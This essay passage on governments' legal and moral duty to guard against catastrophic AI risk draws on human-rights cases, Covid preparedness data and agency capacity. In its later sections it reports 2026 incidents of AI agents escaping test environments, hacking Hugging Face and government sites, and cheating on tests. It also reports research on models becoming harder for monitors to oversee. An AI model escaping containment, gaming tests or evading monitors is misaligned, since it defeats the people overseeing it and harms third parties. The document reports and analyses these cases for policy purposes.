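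A state must also put such rules into practice. Turkish regulations already required a drainage system to release the gas safely, but nobody had installed one. Turkey blamed the residents for settling there illegally. The judges replied that the authorities had let the residents stay, taxed them and supplied services, and hadn't shown that they ever warned them about the danger. Even a warning wouldn't have been enough without practical measures. By the same reasoning, a government wouldn't meet its duty by publishing reports about dangerous AI models and leaving people to protect themselves.

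Turkey objected that, on a broad reading of Article 2, simply living near an airport or a nuclear power station could violate someone's right to life. The judges avoided this result by leaving governments a good deal of discretion. They said it wasn't their job to choose the best policy for Istanbul's slums, and that they must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. But the authorities had the power to install a gas-extraction system, and doing so wouldn't have taken an excessive share of their resources.

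In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to a natural hazard. Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, had mudslides almost every year. In August 1999 one badly damaged the dam that protected the town. Over the next eleven months a state research institute repeatedly asked for observation posts to warn residents, and a local official asked for money for emergency work on the dam. Nobody acted on these requests. In July 2000 mudslides destroyed the dam and part of a block of flats, and killed at least eight people.

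The Strasbourg judges rejected Russia's defence that the disaster was an act of God. A Russian court had found that mud reached the dam at 2,000 cubic metres a second, four times what the dam could hold, and that nobody could have predicted or stopped it. But the dam was already broken, and the judges found that officials knew any mudslide could be devastating. Russia was free to choose other ways of protecting the town, but it "ended up by taking no measures at all" before the disaster.

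The Court gives governments more latitude in handling dangers from the weather than dangers that people create, so it would presumably give them less latitude on AI. It also held that the extent of the duty depends on how far the authorities can reduce the risk, so it wouldn't require a government to stop an asteroid that nobody could deflect.

Residents also claimed for their ruined flats but lost that part of the case, partly because nobody could show how much destruction a well-kept dam would have prevented. The same difficulty of proof could be a serious obstacle in an AI case. Suppose proper inspections would prevent three in ten AI catastrophes. After any one catastrophe, there is only a 30% chance that inspections would have stopped it. A court that required proof that they *probably* would have stopped it would rule for the government every time, even though the government's neglect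 caused 30% of the deaths over the long run. The Strasbourg judges were less demanding about the deaths in Istanbul, where it was enough for them that gas extraction "could have been an effective measure".

### A danger to everybody

The explosion and the mudslides had already killed people by the time the Court heard those cases. A court that hears cases only after a disaster will rarely see negligent governments that have so far avoided one. Climate change let the judges consider a danger that was still growing and threatened nearly everyone.

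In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four women and an association of older Swiss women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little about global warming. Older women are among those most likely to die in heatwaves. The Court doesn't let people sue simply on behalf of the public, and it set an especially high threshold for climate complaints by individuals. None of the four women met it, but the Court let the association sue under separate rules for organisations.

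The association won. The European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, according to its press release *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). Switzerland had missed an earlier target for cutting emissions and hadn't calculated how much more it could emit. The judges also found unanimously that it had denied the association proper access to a court. They gave governments little discretion over whether to set adequate targets, but a lot over how to meet them. If they treated AI the same way, a government would have to act on a grave danger but could choose how, for example by licensing developers or making them buy insurance.

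The one dissenter, the British judge Tim Eicke, thought the majority had stretched the Convention further than judges legitimately can. The majority also relied on facts that an AI case would lack, namely that governments had accepted the main findings of climate science for decades and had signed treaties about climate change. The judges said they were adapting their rules to the special features of climate change, so it isn't clear that an association of people worried about AI could sue in the same way.

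### From known hazards to disputed ones

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. The argument starts from the *precautionary principle*, which governments endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm.

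Their argument depends on this principle applying outside environmental law. They show that treaties and courts have extended it to chemicals, biotechnology and public health, which makes extending it to AI plausible. But they also cite opposing opinions. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as part of general international law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote a year later that it applied only to the environment.

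The principle must also *require* states to act, not merely allow them to. The international lawyer James Crawford read it as a justification for regulating under uncertainty. On that reading, a country that restricts AI products could cite the principle in answer to a complaint under trade law, but nobody could use it to bring a complaint against a country that does nothing. The best support for a stronger reading comes from a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". But those states had chosen to sponsor the mining, and most governments haven't sponsored a frontier AI developer.

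The hardest step is showing that the right to life includes a duty to protect people from disputed dangers. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the "real and immediate risk" test is restrictive, and object that it would make human rights law less useful against grave but uncertain threats. Their objection is a good reason to change the law, but it isn't evidence that the law has changed.

They do offer such evidence, but most of it concerns hazards that plainly existed. They cite the Istanbul tip as an activity that posed only a potential threat, but the Court noted in that case that no one disputed that the danger was real and immediate. They also cite *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the Court relied on the precautionary principle in a case about a gold mine that used cyanide. The mine had already had a serious spill, and the uncertainty was about whether it had made the applicants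 ill.

Druzin and colleagues' other main source is the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors a worldwide treaty on civil and political rights. In 2019 the Committee said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that a state that fails to do so can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. But the Committee was writing about the environment when it endorsed precaution. They also cite its 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders, in which it considered what rising seas might do to the islanders' homes in 10 to 15 years. The Committee found that Australia had violated some of the islanders' other rights but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them.

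Some dangers from AI are more disputed than others. AI agents have already attacked computers that nobody told them to attack, so a government that ignores the risk of AI cyberattacks looks rather like the councils in Istanbul. Nobody has yet seen people permanently lose control of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of something like that may be zero. Druzin and colleagues reply that most people agree the risk isn't zero. But a risk above zero can't be enough to create a legal duty, because then anyone who could imagine a disaster could demand a law against it.

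There is better support for a more modest conclusion, that a state must take reasonable steps to find out whether a disputed danger is real. In the gold mine case, the judges faulted Romania for failing to assess the risks properly and to inform the public. Scientific uncertainty is a poor excuse for not assessing a risk, since assessment is how a government would reduce the uncertainty. For AI, this duty would support making companies submit models for testing and report dangerous incidents. It would be much harder to justify a duty to ban a type of model this way. Druzin and colleagues don't choose between such measures, because they set out only to establish that some duty exists. European governments could answer that they already meet that duty through the EU's AI Act, although the Act doesn't directly address extinction.

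It is also unclear who could enforce the duty. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that a state can be responsible for serious damage abroad that comes from its territory. That would give people in Paraguay a legal complaint against the United States. But the European Court took a narrower view on the day it decided the Swiss case. Six young people from Portugal had sued 33 countries over climate change, and the Court rejected their case against every country except Portugal because they weren't within those countries' jurisdiction. The United States hasn't ratified the Inter-American human rights convention or accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN committee. These duties are therefore hardest to enforce against the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

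### The American Constitution

The American Constitution also gives people little claim to protection. For about two years, social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, received reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. One of them visited regularly and recorded the boy's injuries, but they left him in his father's care. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

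In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that the county had not violated Joshua DeShaney's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from his father's violence. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that this limits what the state may do and isn't "a guarantee of certain minimal levels of safety and security". As an exception, the state must protect people it has locked up, because they can't look after themselves. Many lower courts also recognise a duty to protect people where officials create the danger. An American might therefore have a constitutional claim if a reckless government laboratory released a dangerous model, but probably not if officials failed to stop a company from releasing one.

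The county had at least as much warning as the officials in Istanbul. In 2001 the European Court found against the United Kingdom in a comparable case, about four children whom social workers had left for years with abusive and neglectful parents. American governments can still have legal duties to protect people. Rehnquist pointed out that the people of Wisconsin could make their officials liable for such failures by changing state law. But legislators can also decline to create that liability, so this option doesn't help someone whose complaint is that the legislators have done nothing.

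Justice William Brennan's dissent, which only two other justices joined, resembles the argument about the lifeguard who keeps other rescuers out of the water. Wisconsin had set up a system in which doctors, neighbours and the police reported suspected child abuse to the county, and after reporting it they would naturally think they had done their part. If the county then did nothing, nobody else was likely to step in, so Brennan argued that the system had left Joshua worse off than if it had not existed.

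Another argument for an American duty starts from the founding. The national government under the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced in 1789, couldn't levy taxes and struggled to keep order. On this argument, Americans created a stronger government to deal with broad threats to their liberty and security, and early state constitutions gave the states a similar job. Heavy reliance on a few AI companies is a threat of this kind, since a failure at one of them could damage the whole economy. A government that knowingly ignores this threat breaks the social contract. To show good faith, governments could buy AI from a wider range of companies and require the largest developers to carry insurance.

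This is good evidence of what the founders thought government was for, but after *DeShaney* a federal court seems unlikely to enforce it. The remedies also suit an economic crisis better than mass death, which no developer could buy enough insurance to cover.

The founding documents come close to premise 3. Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 holds that government exists for the people's "common benefit, protection, and security". If a government proves "inadequate or contrary to these purposes", a majority of the community may reform, alter or abolish it. "Inadequate" seems to cover incapable governments as well as wicked ones. But the right to replace a government belongs to a majority of the community, not to whoever could do the job better. Americans roughly followed this course when they replaced the Articles of Confederation. The framers submitted the Constitution to elected conventions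 in each state instead of taking power because they had a better plan, although they ignored the old rule that all thirteen states had to agree to any change.

Rubenstein, a law professor at the University of Kansas, applies a similar idea within the existing system in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026). He argues that unless Congress acts on AI, the states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. This duty is probably only moral, since *DeShaney* applies to states as much as to the county. His view fits the conclusion that a national government that neglects a danger is in a poor position to stop its provinces from dealing with it. American states also have a general power to protect health and safety, while Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution. But a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, so Congress could still block the states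 without protecting anybody itself.

Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress must act as well as the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. They have a point. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California couldn't negotiate limits on AI with China. Any moral duty the states have is to do what they can, and it doesn't relieve Congress of its own duty.

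### Who governs afterwards

Turkey went on governing Istanbul after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. The Court also criticised Turkey for failing to hold anyone properly to account, since a Turkish court had given two mayors suspended fines worth about 9.70 euros each. Caucasian Knot's *European Court obliges Russia to pay for consequences of mudslide in Kabardino-Balkaria* (2008) reported that Russia had to pay 85,000 euros to six people. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the Court required the Swiss government to review and amend its climate policies (Hösli and Rehmann, 2024). It left the details to Switzerland, under the supervision of a committee of European governments. Within weeks both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough, but nobody suggested that Swiss citizens could therefore stop obeying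 Swiss law.

These judgments would make little sense if failure removed a state's authority. When judges tell a government to regulate a dangerous activity properly, they assume the government has the right to regulate it. If Turkey had lost its authority over the tip when it neglected the methane, the Court would have had nobody to hold to the duty of regulating the site.

This doesn't refute premise 3, which is a moral claim. The treaty that created the European Court didn't give its judges the power to decide whether a state may go on ruling, so their silence about legitimacy is weak evidence that a negligent state keeps its moral right to rule. The cases are better evidence that people can, in practice, hold a state responsible for neglecting a hazard without first deciding who should replace it.

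One international doctrine comes closer to taking away a government's authority. In 2005 the members of the United Nations agreed that when a state manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity, other countries may act through the Security Council, by force if necessary. They left out natural disasters and dangerous technology. Three years later a cyclone killed more than 100,000 people in Myanmar, and the ruling generals held up foreign aid. The French foreign minister proposed using the doctrine to deliver aid without their permission, but other governments refused to extend it to that case.

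## Whether governments can manage AI catastrophe

Nobody can test premise 4 directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened. The evidence comes from how governments have handled other disasters and from much smaller AI incidents in 2026.

State capacity has three parts: learning what is happening, deciding what to do, and enforcing the decision. A government also needs to be able to help the country recover if these fail. Present governments might be hopeless at one of these four tasks and quite good at another, and they could probably acquire some of the abilities they lack.

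### What voters reward

Even a government that can prepare for a disaster may have little reason to. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters give their government a reason to prepare, using data on natural disasters, federal disaster spending and presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The spending was divided between relief, which helps people after a disaster, and preparedness, which is funded beforehand to reduce the damage. If voters judged presidents by how well they protected people, both kinds of spending should have won votes.

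Voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness. When relief payments doubled before an election, the president's party gained about half a percentage point of the vote on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness was worth about $15 in future damage avoided. By that estimate, spending $100 million on flood defences would prevent $1.5 billion in damage but win the president no votes. Spending the same money on relief after the flood would make good at most $100 million of damage, but voters would reward him for it. Preparedness got 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

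The terrorism insurance programme mostly promises money after an attack. Politicians should like that kind of measure if Healy and Malhotra are right, so the programme's support from both parties is not a clear exception.

The incentives are probably worse for AI. Hurricanes return to the same coasts, so voters there get several chances to see whether the sea wall held, while nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. But a later study, described in Route Fifty, found that people oppose preparedness spending mainly because they know too little about its advantages over relief, not because they have never been through a disaster. If the same is true of AI, politicians could win support for precautions by explaining their advantages before a catastrophe happens.

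Weak incentives don't make a government incapable. Congress could have paid for more flood defences in any of those years. Under the narrower version of premise 3, its failure to do so counts against it more than inability would, although voters who reward the wrong thing share some of the blame.

### How the best-prepared countries met Covid-19

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, just before Covid-19 began to spread. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It ranked the United States first, with 83.5, the United Kingdom second, with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th, with 54.

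Pandemic deaths did not follow the ranking. New Zealand had fewer deaths than in a normal year, according to estimates by *The Economist* cited in *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*. The United States had a high death rate, though Russia, Mexico and India had higher ones. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an early comparison of many countries, found that their scores correlated poorly with their death rates up to July 2020.

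Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, the better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52 between preparedness and death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that the better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

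The best-known study of the question, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), compared 177 countries up to September 2021. After allowing for differences such as the age of the population, it found that standard preparedness scores did little to predict how a country fared. Trust was a better predictor, with fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another. The study estimated that, if trust was the cause, the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, and about 40% fewer if they had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do.

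Part of the puzzle about preparedness came from how countries counted deaths. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million to the virus. If one has good laboratories and records 90% of the deaths, while the other records 40%, the first will report 900 deaths per million and the second 400. The country that is better at detecting disease will appear to have more than twice the death rate. Countries with high preparedness scores also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

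A 2024 reanalysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, corrects for both problems. It compares countries 300 days after their first case, holding income constant. Using reported deaths, each extra 10% on the index was associated with a death rate about 3% higher. After adding the deaths that countries had missed, the rate was about 7% lower, and after also adjusting for age, it was about 10% lower. The uncertainty is large, and even the last figure is only just distinguishable from no effect. The relationship was stronger at 100 days, when the corrected death rate was about 16% lower.

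So preparation probably saved lives, though not as many as the index's designers might have hoped. It took years to find this out, even though the pandemic killed millions of people and every country was measuring it. Anyone who judged governments by their reported deaths in the summer of 2020 could have concluded that preparation made the pandemic worse. We shouldn't expect to learn more quickly whether a government is good at preventing a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

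The finding about trust creates an awkward problem for the four-premise argument, since believing premise 4 could help make it true. If people decide that their government can't protect them and that they therefore owe it nothing, they are less likely to stay at home when it asks them to, or to accept a vaccine, which makes the government less able to protect them.

In the reanalysis, the ability to detect disease had the strongest link to lower death rates. A given rise in the detection score was associated with death rates about 27% lower, compared with about 15% lower for the same rise in the general readiness score. If detection matters as much with AI, the events of 2026 are not reassuring.

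### Who noticed the agents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that they were looking for material that would help them score higher on the test. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI.

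An earlier episode took longer to become public. Thousands of agents, probably OpenAI's, had been using a German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, but the public heard about it only in September, from independent researchers and Reuters. OpenAI said that there was no clear industry standard for reporting behaviour like this when it isn't an ordinary security breach, and that its own disclosure practices needed to expand, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

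Volunteers then looked for more. One group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Another identified at least 12 previously unreported sites, including one for FBI crime statistics, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

On 17 June, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, apparently to look up school statistics, and made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack it. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that they told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. They also found agents using aggressive methods on the sites of the White House, the Justice Department and agencies in five states. Also on 25 September, OpenAI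 disclosed that its agents had collected data from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and from the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found that the agents had obtained anything from these sites that wasn't already public.

In October, Anthropic said that its agents, like OpenAI's, had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

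It would be unfair to read much into the Education Department's silence, since public websites get plenty of strange traffic and the department said it had seen no effect on its services. None of these incidents came close to being a catastrophe, but smaller incidents like these could show how well a country is handling the danger. The people who noticed them were mostly victims, volunteers and wiki moderators, and no government seems to have been counting them.

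The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, did notice in one case that a model it was testing was trying to cheat. The model was so persistent that it reached outside the test and set off an alert in the institute's own security system. The institute says the model did no damage.

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best example of a government building the ability to understand AI. It has existed since November 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had spent two years testing models in areas that included hacking, biology, chemistry and the ability to act alone, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and attracted good technical staff despite paying less than the companies. The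 British government clearly has some knowledge of what the models can do.

The work is getting harder, though. One way to control an AI agent is to have a monitor, often another AI model, check its actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. In December 2026 the institute's researchers reported that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the newest models solve more hard problems without writing down any reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals.

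When a monitor faces thousands of attempts to do something forbidden, a small drop in its success rate means it misses many more. A monitor that catches 99% of 10,000 attempts will miss 100. If newer models bring its success rate down to 95%, which still sounds very reliable, it will miss 500.

The institute has had trouble containing models too. In July, an Anthropic model it was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute was at least open about what had gone wrong, and later published an investigation. The incident is some evidence that a public laboratory wouldn't automatically keep dangerous models more safely than a private one.

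Governments can therefore detect dangerous abilities in models that companies show them, but they are much less able to see what models are doing inside the companies, where most of these incidents began.

### Deciding before the danger is clear

Several legislatures have shown that they can make decisions about AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents. But Booth points out that the laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack, and that the governor signed a weaker one after companies lobbied against it. If he is right, New York knew how to write the law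 it needed but lacked the will to enact it, much as Sirota says.

Dean Ball thinks democracies are slow for good reasons. Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because it is supposed to respond to an impulse from the people. A government that acts earlier has to rely on somebody's forecast. Ball would bet his own money on his view of the future of AI, but he wants to be much more than 60 or 70% confident before recommending policies that affect everyone else. He also worries that early rules are hard to undo.

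Ball's best example is a model that keeps learning new skills after its release. Developers might achieve this by giving models an enormous working memory, in which case governing them wouldn't change much. Or they might build models that keep altering themselves as they work, which would create new dangers and call for different rules. In 2025 Ball didn't know which would happen, and he didn't want legislators to commit to either.

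Ball makes exceptions where the problem is already well defined. Mathematicians have very good reason to think that a powerful quantum computer could break today's encryption, so the US government has set standards for new encryption that should withstand one. He also makes exceptions for biosecurity and cybersecurity, though he thinks those problems are more diffuse. This is a large concession, since engineered pandemics and cyberattacks are two of the main ways AI could kill many people. His case for waiting applies mostly to the governance of AI systems as a whole, including any rules against losing control of them.

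Ball opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, but later supported SB 53, partly because a new generation of models had convinced him that AI was advancing quickly. He told the interviewer that the delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had occurred that the first bill would have prevented. But one year without such a catastrophe is weak evidence, since we would expect that even if the delay had been reckless.

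The main objection to a reactive government is that it won't have the inspectors it needs when it has to respond. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that institutions that can govern well take a long time to build, and that if governments begin only when the risks are unmistakable, the time for a proportionate response will probably have passed. For example, a government might need four years to recruit experts, pass a law that gives them access to models and learn to use that access. If clear evidence of danger arrives one year before the catastrophe, a government that starts then will be ready three years after it.

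Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate without yet regulating very much. They want companies to report more about their models, protection for employees who raise concerns, and legal definitions that officials can update without new legislation. They also want governments to be able to test models before release and to share what they learn with close allies. Most of this would be useful whatever the answer to Ball's question about learning, because an inspector who understands the models can help write either set of rules.

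They say that these measures would place only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That is plausible for hiring experts, but their list also includes mandatory testing, which could delay a product and give competitors time to catch up. They also argue that, if AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds would be worth its cost. But by Shulman and Thornley's figures, a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk is worth less than many government programmes cost.

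Neither side wants strict rules for AI now. Ball likes modest measures such as SB 53, and Winter and Bullock want to avoid overregulation. They disagree about whether to extend present institutions. Ball expects AI to change government, and asks why anyone would work so hard to adapt institutions that everybody admits are ageing. Even if AI eventually gives us better ones, somebody will have to handle the dangers that arrive first. In 2026, agents were already attacking companies, and state disclosure laws didn't require anyone to report the attacks.

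Ball is more convincing about detailed rules, which might easily have covered the wrong kind of model, and Winter and Bullock are more convincing about expertise and access to information. If the danger turns out to be small, a government that hired too many inspectors will have wasted some money, but it can lay them off.

### Making companies comply

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its early access to the most advanced models has been under threat. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices that developers and others use to manage risk, but said it wasn't seeking to mandate requirements.

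A company may show more to a tester who can't punish it, just as pilots report their own mistakes more readily when they won't lose their licences. But the companies most willing to take risks are also the most likely to withhold their models, so voluntary testing works less well for the developers that most need it.

Other governments have copied the British model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Germany now has a new institute, and in June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a joint statement by the British and German governments about collaborating to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. More institutes mean more people who understand the technology, but expertise alone doesn't give any institute power over a company in California.

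Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). These powers matter for countries with no frontier developer, such as Paraguay, which can't threaten to shut an American company out of a large market as the EU can.

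The fines alone may not change much. The safety measure that the imaginary trillion-dollar company turned down would have cost its shareholders a net $4.5 billion a year. If the company had a turnover of $100 billion, the largest possible fine would be $3 billion, so it would save money by leaving the measure out even if it paid that fine every year. Losing access to European customers would be a much more serious threat.

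The first real test may come soon. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over the agents that had escaped from test environments. According to an October article in The Next Web, some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU's powers begin only after the stage at which most known incidents happened. The Commission could still inspect the finished product, but the company might already have lost control of the model while developing it.

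The American government is in the best position to enforce rules, because most of the leading companies are in the United States. It relies largely on voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord of September 2026, although the Sanders and Casar bill would give a new federal agency far stronger powers. The government also has some influence without new laws. In July OpenAI was seeking its approval to release the company's most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

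That influence did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI largely managed the aftermath itself. It paused training for two weeks, then paused again in September after an agent got out a second time. Fortune reported that OpenAI also brought in three outside researchers but set the terms of their review, which covered roughly the week of the breach. OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping, especially as its competitors could carry on, but it decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

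Even a government with all the powers it wanted would have trouble controlling *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Experts told Axios in July that such models, especially Chinese ones, would be able to repeat the attack on Hugging Face within months, and that removing their safeguards is trivial. A regulator can stop a company from offering a service, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Premise 4, in its strong sense, comes closest to being true for these models. The best chance to control them is before their release, and for a foreign model that requires the cooperation of the other country's government.

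### Recovering from an attack

Once a dangerous model is loose or in the wrong hands, the harm it does depends largely on how well hospitals, power companies and public offices can withstand it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is responsible for helping them deal with cyberattacks. It lost about a third of its staff between the beginning of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It hadn't replaced its chief AI officer, and when Anthropic first gave some agencies access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, CISA wasn't among them.

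Some experts doubted that CISA had been very effective even before the cuts, and by May its acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people. But its history shows a risk in Winter and Bullock's plan, which depends on governments building capacity and keeping it for years before they need it. If voters behave as Healy and Malhotra describe, they are unlikely to punish a president who cuts an agency whose job is to prepare.

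Former officials and security experts expect accidents in the government's own systems too. One told Nextgov/FCW, for *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), that the chance of a comparable accident in a federal network was seven in ten. This was an off-the-cuff guess, and security companies benefit when people worry about security, but the reasons given were specific. Federal networks are often old, contractors have access to many of them, and some civilian agencies lack the staff and equipment to contain an agent that gets in.

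Most of those experts also thought familiar precautions still work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stole passwords and moved from one system to the next, as human hackers have done for decades, only faster. Separating important systems and limiting what any one account can do would slow such agents down. Governments know how to do this but haven't done it everywhere, because the work is expensive and tedious and the attacks it prevents go unseen.

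For cyberattacks, then, it is mostly wrong to say that governments cannot manage the risk. The governor of New York could have signed the stronger law, the White House could have kept CISA's staff, and Parliament could give the British institute a legal right to inspect models. The narrower version of premise 3 applies to governments that have the power to take such steps but don't, and they can't excuse their inaction by saying the technology moved too fast.

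An engineered pandemic would be harder to handle, although the Covid-19 evidence suggests that good surveillance and public trust would save some lives. Recovery efforts would help little if people permanently lost control of AI, since the systems would presumably resist attempts to take control back. A government therefore has to rely on noticing that danger early and stopping the developer in time. Companies don't yet know how to guarantee that their models will behave safely, and the tools for monitoring them are getting weaker. So it isn't clear that even the most willing government could manage this risk now, except perhaps by preventing anyone from building the most dangerous systems.

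## Private control of dangerous AI

For now, a few companies decide how to build, test and use the most capable AI systems, and everyone else lives with whatever risk those companies find acceptable. Most people never agreed to this arrangement, even in the cities where the companies are based, so if private control is legitimate, it must be for some reason other than their consent.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

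A company that will probably never hurt anyone may still expose people to a small chance of death. Nozick struggled with such cases in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, partly because his view of rights is strict. On his view, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even if she hardly notices the loss. By the same logic, even a tiny chance of killing someone should violate her rights, but then nobody would be allowed to drive. Nozick considered permitting risks whose expected harm is below some limit, but he couldn't find a principled place to set it, since his theory has no such limit for harms that are certain.

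He also asked why we forbid harmful acts at all, when we could let people do them and pay for the damage. One reason is that if anyone could break arms as long as they paid for the damage, everyone would live in fear, and people who were never injured would get no compensation for that fear. Compensation after the fact can also give victims less than they could have negotiated beforehand. Suppose a company gains $1 billion from an experiment that does a town $10 million of harm. The company could compensate the town in full and keep $990 million, but a town that was able to refuse the experiment might have demanded half the gain.

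Dead victims can't be compensated. Nozick noted that a rule permitting any injury as long as the victim is compensated would in practice forbid injuries that nobody can compensate for. So a company that might cause mass death can't justify the risk by promising to pay later, even if it has the money. Soares's idea of paying everyone in advance avoids this problem, but unless people can refuse the payment, someone else still sets the price of their lives.

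That leaves prohibition, which Nozick thought could also be unfair. He argued that a society that forbids an epileptic to drive, although he might never have had a seizure at the wheel, should compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for his taxis. But it owes nothing to a man it stops from playing Russian roulette on someone else, partly because driving, unlike that, is an ordinary activity and hard to live without. Hardly anyone trains frontier models, and a company that had to stop would still have the same freedoms as everyone else, so on Nozick's view a government would probably owe it little.

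The company could reply that its risk is more like the risk from traffic than Russian roulette. If hazard B threatened a country of 300 million people, each person's chance of dying from it would be about 1 in 300,000 a year, far below an American's chance of dying on the roads. But drivers mostly impose similar risks on one another, under rules that a public authority made. That authority sets speed limits, tests new drivers and takes licences away, and the people in danger can vote for whoever appoints its officials. If AI companies had a licence of this kind, they could point to it. At present they can mostly point only to the absence of a law against what they do, which leaves them legally free to do it but doesn't show that the people at risk have any reason to accept it.

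### Why leave companies in charge?

Companies might say that their models are their property because they paid for the chips and hired the engineers. Ownership is a good reason why a rival or a minister may not simply take a model, but it has never included a right to endanger others. Even Nozick, a strong defender of property rights, wrote that the owner of a knife may leave it where he likes, but not in someone else's chest.

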